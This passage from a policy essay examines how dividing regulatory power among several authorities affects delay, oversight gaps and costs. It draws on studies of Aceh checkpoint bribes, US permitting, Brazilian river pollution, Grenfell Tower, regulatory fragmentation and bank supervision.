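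The car-park model predicts an even smaller benefit. With its simple demand curve, cutting the number of vetoes from 90 to 18 would lower the total price by only about 4 per cent. Officers in Aceh evidently took much less than the model predicts they could. Olken and Barron also estimate that the officers had very little bargaining power, and call this a puzzle.

It is less certain that the officers acted independently. If a single commander had set all the bribes, the total would have stayed the same regardless of the number of checkpoints, and most of the North Sumatra estimates cannot rule this out. Comparisons between districts within each trip suggest that officers set their own prices. But when Olken and Barron used troop numbers to isolate the effect of the withdrawal, the district estimates became too imprecise to confirm this.

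Bribes also depended on where a checkpoint came in the trip. On the Meulaboh road, they were about 16 per cent higher at the end than at the beginning. The surveyors travelled in both directions, so Olken and Barron could compare the same checkpoint when it came early and when it came late. They explain the difference as a result of bargaining. Suppose a completed trip is worth $100 and each of two officers can extract half of whatever the driver stands to lose. The second officer takes $50. That leaves the driver only $50 to lose at the first checkpoint, so the first officer can take only $25.

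A company that has spent years obtaining three approvals is in a similar position when it reaches the fourth authority, which is another reason to prefer parallel reviews. But bribes did not clearly rise along the road from Banda Aceh, perhaps because trucks might stop at cities on the way and officers could not tell how far a driver still had to go.

The trucks came from firms willing to cooperate, so they may not represent all traffic. More importantly, the officers kept the money, whereas a regulator who orders another study gains only information or an easier job. The study is good evidence that people with vetoes respond to how many others hold one, but much weaker evidence about how long honest regulators take to decide.

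### How long American permits take

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, including licensing many private projects. The fullest form of review is an environmental impact statement. deWitt and deWitt looked at 2,095 statements that agencies published between 1998 and 2006 and found that they had taken from 51 days to 18.4 years.

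The White House Council on Environmental Quality, or CEQ (2018), later reported that reviews took 4.5 years on average, but cautioned that the work was not continuous. Reviews stop and start because of the applicant, Congress, local interests or the needs of other agencies taking part. The official figures also leave out the time some applicants spend obtaining other agencies' approval before the review formally begins.

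Most projects never need a full statement. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) analysed the largest public collection of these reviews, including about 32,000 that concerned energy. Agencies handled 91 per cent of the energy reviews through categorical exclusions, which cover routine kinds of action and take days or weeks. The long average review times cited in political debates apply to a small minority of projects, though these include some of the biggest.

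Hydropower comes closer to joint approval. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses about 2,500 dams and other plants that the federal government does not own. According to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, or NREL (2021), licensing requires the involvement of up to 11 federal and state agencies. Some can write binding conditions into the licence, while others may only comment. Troutman Energy Report's *Department of Energy Issues Report on Hydropower Permitting* (2021) notes that more agencies are involved in the United States than in the other countries compared.

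Kosnik's *Sources of Bureaucratic Delay* (2006) found that new licences for existing dams had taken from ten months to more than sixteen years. NREL attributes the variation partly to the many approvals the process has accumulated. That is plausible, but the variation alone doesn't show what caused it. In 2001 the GAO, Congress's auditor, complained in *Licensing Hydropower Projects* that nobody could judge reforms without better data on time and cost.

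Ulibarri (2017), in *Does collaboration affect the duration of environmental permitting processes?*, studied 24 dam relicensings in 12 states that ended between 2007 and 2012. The median relicensing took about five and a half years. Ulibarri surveyed participants about how far they had negotiated, trusted each other and worked towards shared decisions, and used 231 of their responses. She then used a statistical model to estimate how the time taken to get a licence related to this collaboration, the legal requirements and the features of each dam.

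Collaboration made no measurable difference to how long the process took. Ulibarri suggests that meetings may slow the process in some cases and early agreement may speed it up in others, so that the effects cancel out. If so, some of the coordination that joint approval requires may add less delay than critics fear. The survey measured how well participants worked together, not how many had a veto, so the result does not show that having many agencies is harmless.

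Relicensing took longer when endangered aquatic species lived in the project area, which required FERC to consult a federal wildlife agency separately. The overall time was no different when a dam stood on federal land, even though the agency managing that land could impose conditions. Land agencies submitted their conditions while others were commenting, so this step would not be expected to add time. However, with only 24 cases, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

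Most of the variation arose after the utility filed its application, while the agencies were deciding on it. A newer licensing process with strict deadlines was faster in that phase but slower while utilities were preparing their applications.

### Harder projects draw in more agencies

A dam that threatens a rare fish requires an extra consultation, but it also raises a harder biological question. Even a single regulator with full authority would have to find out whether the fish would survive. Comparing that dam with a simpler one therefore mixes the effect of an additional agency with that of a harder problem.

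Suppose that simple dams involve two agencies and take three years, while difficult ones involve six agencies and take seven. The difference could arise because each additional agency adds a year, or because the difficult dams need four more years of study and the agencies add nothing.

A project's difficulty probably affects how long approval takes. Zapatka and Landau found that larger solar projects tend to get deeper reviews. The Department of Energy reports that environmental complexity can lengthen hydropower licensing, and that disputes over studies prolong it. In Ulibarri's sample, plants with more generating capacity also took longer to license.

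Run-of-river plants were the slowest to be licensed in Ulibarri's sample, even though they usually do less environmental damage than storage dams, so complexity does not explain all of the delay. Many of these plants belonged to rural cooperatives or paper companies, which probably had less experience and money for licensing than a large utility. If that is why they were slow, applicants may be partly responsible for delays that seem to result from involving many agencies.

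Federal land is a more useful comparison than endangered species because it can add an authority without making the biology much harder. But dams on federal land may still differ from others in ways the model did not include. A before-and-after comparison would be stronger if the reform removed an approval for unrelated reasons, as the peace agreement removed checkpoints without changing the road through North Sumatra. The Aceh study is the most convincing on cause and effect, but the permit studies are closer to the kind of regulation at issue.

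### When delay is worth its cost

An additional approval is worth having if the harm that only it would prevent outweighs the cost of waiting for it. Suppose that each month of delay costs an AI developer and its customers $2 million, and that a fifth authority has a 2 per cent chance of finding a flaw that the others would miss and that would do $200 million of damage. Its review is worth $4 million on average. In the earlier example, a fifth review adds three months to a sequence, which costs $6 million, but only 0.6 months to parallel reviews, which costs $1.2 million. The fifth review is therefore worth adding in this case only if the reviews run in parallel.

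The case for waiting is stronger when a mistake would be hard to undo. A hydropower licence lasts 30 to 50 years, so spending a few years on its terms may be reasonable. Several developers told the laboratory that produced the hydropower study (now called NLR) that the Endangered Species Act was the main reason their licensing took so long. The laboratory also credits the act with keeping 99 per cent of protected species from extinction. That figure covers the whole act and does not measure how much the consultations over dams contributed, but because extinction is permanent, even a small reduction in the risk may justify a long review.

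A longer review may also prevent trouble later. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions from thirteen years and found that opponents were less likely to challenge an impact statement when the agency had spent more time preparing it. Controversy is unlikely to explain this, since controversial projects should both take longer and attract more lawsuits. But the extra time may have gone into better work by a single agency, so the finding does not show that giving more agencies a veto helps. Lawsuits were also rare, at about one for every 450 decisions under NEPA, though many of those decisions were minor.

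Here too, the effect of delay depends on what happens by default. A dam whose licence has expired normally keeps running on its old terms until FERC decides, so slow agencies may harm the river more than the owner. Kosnik found that environmental groups slowed relicensing overall, even though they seemed to have good reason to want it done quickly. They may have been holding out for stricter conditions in the new licence, which would apply for decades.

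## When any authority may act: backup or neglect

Under parallel powers, no authority has to wait for another, so most of the delays of joint approval disappear. If one authority overlooks a danger, another may catch it. However, an authority that knows others could act may leave the danger to them. Adding an authority therefore helps when the existing ones fail to act by mistake, but it can make things worse when they would prefer somebody else to do the work.

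### Catching another regulator's mistakes

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the common view that duplication in government is wasteful. He pointed out that engineers duplicate parts on purpose. If a car has two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. A third circuit cuts the risk to one in a thousand. Landau thought that overlapping agencies could likewise make a government more reliable than any of its parts.

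Suppose three regulators each examine a dangerous product, any of them may ban it, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, so together they would let through fewer than one dangerous product in a hundred.

But regulators often make the same mistakes, because they read the same safety report from the manufacturer, use the same laboratory or hire people with the same training. Suppose half of each regulator's misses come from a blind spot they all share. All three then miss the danger together in 10 per cent of cases. In the other 90 per cent, each still misses it about 11 per cent of the time for its own reasons, but all three rarely do so at once. The overall chance that nobody notices is about 0.10, more than twelve times as high as before.

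| Regulators checking a dangerous product | All miss it, if mistakes are independent | All miss it, if half of each one's misses come from a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |

When the regulators share a blind spot, the second still removes nearly half of the risk, but the third adds almost no protection. This fits Jonathan Bendor's findings in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of overlapping public transport agencies in American cities. Overlap can improve reliability without full independence, as long as the agencies do not always fail together. A legislature that already has two regulators with a shared blind spot would gain much more by giving one of them its own laboratory than by creating a third regulator.

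### The price in false alarms

Regulators can also make the opposite mistake and stop something safe. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) builds on Landau's work to develop a theory that covers both kinds of error. An arrangement that reduces one kind usually increases the other.

If each of the three regulators wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe products, and any one objection is enough to stop a product, together they stop about 14 per cent of safe products. Suppose that firms submit 1,000 products, of which ten are dangerous. A single regulator catches eight of the ten and wrongly stops about 50 safe ones. Three independent regulators catch nearly all ten but wrongly stop about 141 safe ones. The two additional regulators therefore catch about two more dangerous products and stop about 92 more safe ones. Adding them is worthwhile only if letting a dangerous product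 through does at least about 48 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. If the regulators share the blind spot described above, that figure rises to about 93, because the additional regulators catch only about one more dangerous product.

A legislature can change the balance by changing how many regulators must object:

| Objections needed to stop a product | Dangerous products missed | Safe products stopped |
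|---|---|---|
| One, from a single regulator | 20% | 5% |
| One of three | 0.8% | 14% |
| Two of three | 10% | 0.7% |
| All three | 49% | 0.01% |

If two of three regulators must object to block a product, fewer dangerous products get through and fewer safe ones are blocked than with a single regulator. However, all three must review each product, and none can act alone in an emergency. If all three must object, they have to approve any restriction jointly, and almost half of the dangerous products get through.

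The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 shows how a right to object can fail as a safeguard. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials questioned the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. A presidential commission later concluded that they had done so to accommodate a major customer. The company's judgement was therefore not independent of NASA's, and the second check added much less safety than an independent one would have.

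### Why each authority may leave a case to the others

We have assumed so far that every regulator acts whenever it notices a danger. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) examined a situation where everyone has noticed the problem but each would prefer someone else to deal with it.

Suppose several authorities each want the household device to stop leaking medical details, and each values that result at *b*. One investigation is enough to stop the leak, and it costs the authority that carries it out *c*, which is less than *b*. If only one authority had jurisdiction, it would investigate, since it would gain *b* − *c*. When several do, each does best if another investigates, but all of them lose if nobody does.

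Let *q* be the chance that any one authority stays out. An authority that investigates gains *b* − *c* for certain. One that stays out gains *b* unless all of the *n* − 1 others also stay out, which happens with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. If the authorities are alike and cannot consult each other, the only stable outcome in which they all behave the same way is one where both choices are equally good, so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ must equal *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* stay out is then *c*/*b* raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

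Suppose an investigation costs a quarter of what the result is worth. With two authorities, each stays out a quarter of the time, and nobody acts in about 6 per cent of cases. With four, each stays out 63 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in about 16 per cent. The share of neglected cases approaches 25 per cent as the number of authorities grows. Each authority's average gain is still *b* − *c*, the same as if it did the job itself, because the losses from neglected cases cancel out the savings in effort.

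Other outcomes are also stable. If everyone expects the data-protection authority to investigate, that authority has reason to do so and the others have reason to wait. Diekmann's formula describes authorities without such an expectation, though a telephone call might be enough to create one.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied a similar problem in 1968. Each participant sat alone and heard, over an intercom, another person apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought there was one other listener and 31 per cent of those who thought there were four.

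However, the victim's chances barely changed, because the larger number of people made up for each person doing less. The other listeners were recordings, but if real people had made the same choices independently, at least one would have gone for help about 86 per cent of the time with two listeners and about 84 per cent with five. Later experiments have also given little support to the prediction that larger groups fail more often. *Let George Do It* observes that large groups that have overcome the temptation to leave the work to others are easy to find.

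The experiments suggest that Diekmann's formula exaggerates the danger of adding authorities. They are also evidence against Landau's hope, which implies that five potential helpers would be far more reliable than one. But regulators, unlike strangers in an emergency, have time to talk and will deal with each other for years, so they can agree on who takes which kind of case.

### The regulatory commons

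In Diekmann's model, the authorities all want the harm to stop. Buzbee's theory of the regulatory commons assumes that regulators and legislators also care about getting credit and avoiding blame. The commons they share and neglect is the opportunity to regulate. The theory applies where several regulators have potential power over a problem, none has primacy, and the area or subject each covers does not match the causes and effects of the harm.

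In such cases, people who want action do not know which regulator to contact. Suppose that 900 people complain about the leaking device, and any regulator would open a case after 500 complaints. A single regulator that received all the complaints would open a case, but if they were spread evenly over three, each would receive 300 and conclude that the problem is minor.

Sharing blame also weakens each regulator's incentive to act. Suppose an investigation takes 3 units of effort, and a single responsible regulator would lose 10 units of reputation in a scandal over an ignored problem. That regulator investigates. If four regulators would share the blame equally, each would lose only 2.5 units, so none of them investigates, even when certain that the others won't. The four therefore neglect every case, whereas four authorities in Diekmann's game neglect only some.

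A regulator that acts anyway also risks wasting its effort, because it does not control the other regulators and their decisions may make its rules ineffective.

Buzbee expects divided authority to produce long periods of inattention, interrupted by occasional and sometimes strict rules after an event has convinced the public that there is a crisis. Both lax and strict regulation can fit this theory, which makes it harder to test. A fair test would look at timing. If he is right, new rules should follow well-publicised disasters more closely than they follow the first good evidence of harm.

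An authority may also hold back because another has already done part of the job. In *When Is Two a Crowd?* (2007), Adler describes how a federal minimum standard could leave a state with weaker environmental protection than it would have had otherwise. Suppose a state programme would provide 10 units of benefit and cost 6 to set up and run. Without federal rules, the state would eventually adopt it. If a federal standard already provides 7 of the 10 units, the programme would add only 3, which is less than its cost, so the state doesn't adopt it and residents get 7 units of benefit instead of 10.

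Federal action can also encourage state regulation by drawing attention to a problem or making a state programme cheaper, for example by paying for the science. Adler found that the history of wetland regulation was consistent with crowding out but did not prove it.

### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

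Engineers call the first a common-mode error, meaning that one fault defeats the whole system. If each guard has a one in a thousand chance of secretly working with the attackers, a force of 20 has about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one such insider, and a force of 100 almost 10 per cent. Regulators face a milder version of this problem, since each additional authority that holds a firm's secrets is another place from which someone could steal them.

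Sagan also described social shirking, in which guards become less watchful because they count on their colleagues. This resembles Diekmann's game, except that guards can relax without deciding to ignore a particular intruder. Finally, people may overcompensate for better protection by taking more risks, as a driver might go faster after hearing that the car has a second brake circuit. A company might test its own products less carefully because it expects four regulators to check them.

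Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but not how strong the effect is at a real site.

Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested further ways a larger guard force might do harm, such as making guards feel less like valued members of a team. Interviews with guards and other sources suggested that these effects had occurred at some nuclear plants after regulators ordered more security. But Bunn noted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Nor do they show that adding regulators would bring no substantial benefit.

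### Rivers in Brazil

The most detailed measurements of neglect come from Brazil, where the number of municipalities rose by 34 per cent between 1988 and 1996, from 4,124 to 5,507. According to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026), federal subsidies were generous and the rules made it easy for districts to break away, until a constitutional amendment in 1996 almost ended the splits. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, used these splits to measure how pollution in a river changes when more local governments share it.

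The municipalities, which Lipscomb and Mobarak call counties, can fine polluters and set stricter standards than the national ones. They also decide whether people may settle near the water where there are no sewers. State and federal authorities regulate pollution too. Lipscomb and Mobarak studied borders between counties in the same state, so the same higher authorities had power on both sides of each border.

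Lipscomb and Mobarak assumed that county officials care only about their own residents. Sewage that enters a river where it flows into the county passes all of those residents, while sewage that enters just before the river leaves mostly harms the next county. Officials would therefore be strictest where the river enters and most lenient near its exit. When a county splits in the middle, the old midpoint becomes an exit, and the officials upstream stop counting the harm below it. In their model, pollution rises towards each exit at an increasing rate, this trend breaks at the border, and every additional border makes the river dirtier.

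Lipscomb and Mobarak used data collected between 1990 and 2007 at 372 pairs of neighbouring monitoring stations. Border changes affected 191 of the pairs. The stations stayed in place while the borders moved, so they could compare the same stretch of river before and after a change. They measured pollution by how much oxygen a litre of water uses up as its organic matter breaks down. Unpolluted water uses 2 milligrams or less, and raw sewage at least 300.

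Pollution rose by 1.5 to 3 per cent with each kilometre the river flowed towards its exit from a county. Each additional border added about 3 per cent. Splitting a county added one border downstream of a typical station and cut the station's distance to the river's exit from six kilometres to three. Together these changes raised pollution by about 9 per cent, from 3.5 milligrams to almost 4. Water above 4 milligrams is considered unfit for recreation. The new counties together had more money to spend than the old one, which should have made the water cleaner.

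Counties do not split at random, and a fast-growing town may be more likely both to break away and to pollute. When Lipscomb and Mobarak controlled for whether a county had split, the estimate for each border rose to about 5 per cent, though the estimate per kilometre was no longer statistically significant. They also reran the analysis as if the splits had happened earlier than they did. The estimate for these fictitious borders was about 2 per cent each and not statistically significant, but it was too imprecise to rule out that some of the trend had begun before the splits.

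Two other checks support their explanation. Pollution linked to soil erosion, which officials can't easily steer towards a border, did not follow the same pattern. Satellite images showed that night-time light increased faster along the stretches of river that had become the end of a county. This fits the idea that officials let people settle there, although the difference was tiny.

Brazil has set up river basin committees in which upstream and downstream governments negotiate. Pollution rose by about 2.1 per cent per kilometre towards the border where a river leaves a jurisdiction when no committee operated, but by only 0.3 per cent when one did. The difference is encouraging but not statistically significant, and only 23 stations were in the group with committees. Lipscomb and Mobarak also report that the border effect disappeared when neighbouring mayors belonged to the same party, but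 their table appears to show a change of only about 0.1 percentage points per kilometre, so this result is doubtful.

Sigman's *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (2005) reached a similar conclusion about American rivers. It estimated that free riding by states that had taken charge of enforcing the Clean Water Act lowered river water quality by about 4 per cent.

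The upstream counties in Brazil let their own residents benefit at the expense of people who couldn't vote for them, whereas the authorities in Diekmann's model wait for somebody else to act. The study is therefore strong evidence that authorities neglect harm that falls outside their borders, but not that the number of authorities leads to neglect by itself. It also shows that a second authority with power over the whole area does not guarantee adequate oversight, because the states could have acted and evidently did not do enough.

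### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread within a few hours over almost all of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It killed 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response*. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in panels with a highly flammable plastic core. A public inquiry led by Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, published its final report in September 2024.

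The inquiry found that construction regulation had become too complex and fragmented. One government department wrote the building regulations and the official guidance, another was responsible for fire and rescue services, and a third regulated products. Local councils and private inspectors both checked building work. Commercial bodies tested and certified construction products, and trading standards officers enforced the law on their sale.

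Builders could choose between a council and a private inspector, so they could look for the more lenient one. The inquiry thought that private inspectors' interest in winning and keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public. At Grenfell, however, the local council checked the work, so this conflict was not what went wrong. The inquiry found that the council's building control department failed in its legal duty to make sure that the design complied with the regulations.

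The inquiry described something very close to social shirking among the firms. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding subcontractor each assumed that someone else was responsible for fire safety. A fire engineering firm had begun a safety strategy for the refurbishment but never completed it. Any of these firms could have asked whether the panels were safe, but each had reason to think another already had.

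The panels also had a misleading certificate, because the manufacturer had withheld poor test results from the body that issued it. An architect, a contractor and a building inspector who all relied on that certificate would have provided only one check between them.

Divided responsibility does not explain everything, though. In a government-funded test in 2001, panels of this type burned violently. The department in charge of the building regulations was responsible for the guidance and had the power to tighten it, but it neither did so nor published the result. The inquiry also investigated a single disaster, so it can't show how often the same arrangement had prevented one. What followed does fit Buzbee's prediction of strict reform after a crisis. The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response One Year On* covers, among other reforms, plans for a single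 construction regulator.

### Cost, duty, blame and independence

Landau's agencies make mistakes but never shirk, and Diekmann's shirk but never make mistakes. Real authorities do both. Suppose that each authority notices a harm 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that one that notices must decide whether to act without knowing who else has noticed. The same reasoning as before then gives the chance that nobody acts:

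| Authorities | If acting costs a quarter of the benefit | If acting costs a hundredth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 13% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 21% | 0.6% |

When action takes a lot of resources, a second authority helps a lot, but each one after that makes neglect more likely, and eight do worse than one. When action takes few resources, the first few authorities work almost exactly as Landau hoped. The numbers are invented, and the experiments suggest that people shirk less than this, but the contrast between the two cases is probably right. Overlapping powers should therefore work better for simple steps, such as demanding a document or passing on a warning, than for investigations that take years.

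A clear duty to act can prevent shirking even when acting is burdensome. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* reports that when one member can act more easily than the rest, the group comes to rely on that member. A law can have a similar effect by naming the authority that must act first and giving it the staff to do so. The Grenfell case shows the weakness of relying on this alone, because the named authority can still fail, and by then the others may have stopped checking.

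The law could therefore also set a deadline after which a second authority must act. Suppose the data-protection authority has three months to open a case on the leaking device, after which the product-safety regulator must take over. The second regulator then knows that no one else will act. The drawback is delay, since the first authority may be tempted to let its three months run out. The deadline has to fall before the harm becomes serious.

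Credit and blame affect whether an authority uses its power. The Berry Hill police patrolled beyond their boundary, and some residents there knew to credit them for it. But few people would know which of four regulators had failed to investigate a leak. A legislature could make such failures easier to trace by requiring every authority that turns down a case to record its reasons and say which authority it thinks should take it.

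Independence is harder to arrange, because it conflicts with some of the remedies for neglect. Authorities that meet regularly can settle who will take each case, but they may also begin to share data, consultants and opinions. Two regulators that read the same laboratory report are more likely to make the same mistake about a case, even though they are less likely to leave it to each other. They can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who will examine what, and comparing conclusions only after each has reached its own.

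## What divided regulation costs firms and how enforcement varies

Many firms have to follow rules from several agencies every year. American companies whose business falls under more federal agencies tend to have higher overheads and slower growth, although it is unclear how much of this the agencies cause. Two studies of financial regulation with stronger designs found that the strictness of enforcement depended on which regulator was in charge, even though the rules stayed the same.

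### Measuring how many agencies share a topic

*Regulatory Fragmentation* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025) analyses the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, where agencies publish draft rules, final rules and notices of events such as hearings and enforcement actions. The earlier working paper (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2022) covers about 784,000 documents and describes the method in detail.

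A program first sorted the text into 100 topics using LDA, a statistical technique that groups words that tend to appear together. For example, the researchers labelled the topic containing "species", "habitat" and "population" as "endangered species". The program also estimated how much of each document concerned each topic. The choice of 100 topics was somewhat arbitrary, but the results were similar with 57 and with 1,000.

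The researchers then calculated each agency's share of the words on a topic in a given year. They squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from one. If the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote 100 words on a topic and the Federal Reserve wrote 1,900, their shares would be 5 and 95 per cent, and the topic would score 0.095. A topic split equally between two agencies would score 0.5, and one split equally among ten would score 0.9. The average scores ranged from 0.34 for investment companies to 0.95 for freedom of information, which concerns almost every agency.

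To score individual firms, they ran the same program on companies' annual reports. A firm that devoted 60 per cent of its report to a topic with a score of 0.9, and the rest to one with a score of 0.4, would score 0.7. Hospital companies scored among the lowest, at about 0.73, and several banks scored about 0.87. Banks deal with relatively few topics, but many agencies share them.

As a check, the researchers counted how many agencies mentioned each firm by name in the Register, and found that firms with higher scores were mentioned by a wider spread of agencies. However, the score measures which agencies write about a topic, not which hold decision rights over it. If a main agency writes 900 words on a topic and a minor one writes 100, the score is 0.18. If the main agency then cuts its output to 300 words, the score rises to about 0.38, although neither agency has gained any power. Something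 similar may have happened after the 2016 election, when the scores for energy conservation and endangered species rose. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think the main agencies had less funding and so accounted for less of the activity. The score also can't distinguish cases where agencies must approve something jointly from cases where each can act on its own.

### Costs, growth and entry

The next step was to test whether firms did worse in the year after their score rose. The researchers compared each firm with itself at other times and with others in its industry in the same year. They also allowed for the firm's size, the amount of regulation it faced and the number of topics it dealt with. Their data covered 60,573 company-years. One standard deviation in the score, a measure of how much it typically varies, was 0.027. An increase of that size went with the following changes:

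| Outcome in the following year | Change |
|---|---|
| Overheads | Up by about 1 cent per dollar of assets |
| Productivity | Down by about 3% of a standard deviation |
| Profit | Down by about 1 cent per dollar of assets |
| Growth in sales | Down by about 4 percentage points |
| Growth in assets | Down by 5 to 6 percentage points |
| Companies going public in the firm's industry | 0.67 fewer |
| Listed companies in the firm's industry | 6.1 fewer |

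The productivity estimate is the least certain. Overheads averaged about 27 cents per dollar of assets, so one more cent is a modest increase. But sales grew by about 11 per cent a year on average, so losing 4 points of that growth would be serious.

The growth estimates look too large to apply to the whole economy. *Regulators and Gatekeepers*, from Drexel University's LeBow College of Business, reports that firms' scores fell from about 0.85 to 0.75 between 1994 and 2019. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that this fall should have raised annual sales growth by almost 15 percentage points, which is implausible. The study compares firms within the same year, so it doesn't capture changes that affect all firms equally and is a poor guide to what a nationwide reform would achieve.

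For the figures on entry, each firm's "industry" consisted of the listed companies that described their products in similar terms, and the median firm had 26 of these. The number of companies that left an industry but kept trading also rose, by 8.6 per cent. In the 2025 article, Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that small firms in particular became more likely to leave. That is plausible, because part of the cost of dealing with another agency, such as having somebody read its rules, is the same whether a company has 50 employees or 50,000.

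### Duplication or inconsistency

Fragmentation could burden firms through duplication, like the AI developer's repeated safety test, or through inconsistency, like the conflicting orders about its user logs. To separate the two, the researchers used the documents that agencies wrote jointly, about a fifth of the total. Agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other in it, so any remaining burden should come mostly from duplication. The researchers identified the topics where most documents had two or more agencies as authors, then the firms that devoted most of their annual reports to those topics.

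Fragmentation hurt these firms less than other firms by some measures. Its effect on overheads was about a fifth smaller, its effect on asset growth about a third smaller, and its effect on profit about half as large. Its effects on sales growth and productivity did not clearly differ between the two groups.

The 2025 article concludes that inconsistency matters more than duplication, but the figures in the working paper support a weaker conclusion. If joint documents removed all inconsistency, duplication would account for about four-fifths of the extra overheads. The true share could be higher if joint documents also reduce duplicate paperwork, or lower if the same agencies contradict each other elsewhere. Inconsistency probably matters, but a reform that only made agencies' rules consistent might leave firms with much of the cost.

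### Cause, effect and public benefit

The study had no event that changed some firms' scores but not others' for reasons unrelated to their business, so other factors could explain some of the results. For example, a firm in trouble might attract several agencies and then grow slowly because of the trouble. The researchers reduced this risk by controlling for cash flow and investment opportunities, and by repeating the analysis without firms that had changed industry or grown or shrunk sharply. When they left out firms whose assets had changed by more than 20 per cent, the estimated effect on sales growth fell by nearly half but remained statistically significant.

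Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2026) write in a summary of the article that they also matched firms to topics at random 1,000 times to check that the results were not accidental. This makes coincidence unlikely but does not rule out a common cause. The evidence that fragmentation harms firms is therefore suggestive, and the size of the harm is uncertain.

The study also leaves out what the public gains from regulation. If a second agency stops a factory from polluting a river, the factory's profits fall and the people downstream benefit, but only the fall in profits appears in the data. The researchers say their findings are not conclusive about whether federal regulation works. One result points to a possible benefit. Firms with higher scores spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they could not tell which agency to lobby. This fits the argument that several regulators are harder to capture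 than one.

Some of the overlap may not serve the public. According to the 2026 summary, staff were more likely to be promoted when their agency became more active, particularly on topics outside its core expertise. Some agencies may therefore take on a topic because it helps their officials' careers.

### Fewer takeovers

Buyers also seem to avoid firms that answer to many agencies. Hasan, Gu and colleagues summarise their research in *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation made a firm about 21.7 per cent less likely to become a takeover target. Such firms were harder to value, with more volatile profits and more disagreement among analysts about their earnings. The effect was strongest in cash deals, where the buyer bears the full risk of a mistake, and in deals across state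 lines.

When a takeover did go ahead, the target's share price reacted more favourably if the firm faced more fragmentation. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the extra difficulty discourages weak bids, so the remaining deals have a better rationale. If they are right, the lost takeovers were often the least valuable ones, and simply counting them overstates the loss to the economy. But shareholders' gains don't show whether a takeover was good for customers or competition.

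One test for cause and effect used Donald Trump's election in 2016, after which overall regulatory fragmentation fell sharply. Firms whose regulation had been highly fragmented then became more likely to attract buyers, relative to other firms. But the new administration also promised general deregulation, which could have made these firms more attractive even if the same number of agencies had still regulated them.

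### One bank, two supervisors

A cleaner test comes from American banks that have both a state and a federal supervisor. At the federal level, the Federal Reserve supervises those that belong to the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the rest. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many of these banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same standards and rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

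*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two supervisors rated the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Because the schedule was fixed in advance, a bank could not arrange for the more lenient supervisor to examine it in a bad year, and there was no reason for federal examinations to coincide repeatedly with declines in a bank's condition.

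Federal supervisors were consistently stricter. They made 62 per cent of the downgrades, and 69 per cent of those that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55 per cent of the upgrades, so a bank's average rating tended to worsen after a federal examination and partly recover after the next state one. Federal and state ratings differed most on the quality of management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

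Under federal supervision, the banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so the stricter supervision did not visibly harm borrowers, at least in the short run.

Stricter supervision is not necessarily better, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. Banks whose past gap between federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger were 40 per cent more likely to become "problem banks", meaning banks rated 4 or 5. This suggests that lenient state supervisors had delayed action the banks needed. However, supervisors assign these ratings, so the outcome depends on their own judgement. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures, but a weak local economy could have caused both the supervisors' leniency and the failures.

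The local economy seems to have influenced state supervisors. They were most lenient, relative to federal supervisors, where unemployment was high, presumably because they feared that a crackdown would hurt local businesses. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The researchers found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

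The rotation covered only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, so the study doesn't show how the two supervisors treat a bank already in serious trouble. Leniency towards a healthy bank may still matter later. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study the financial crisis, on the reasoning that banks that examiners identified as troubled early on would receive more scrutiny throughout the crisis.

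### Investment advisers under new regulators
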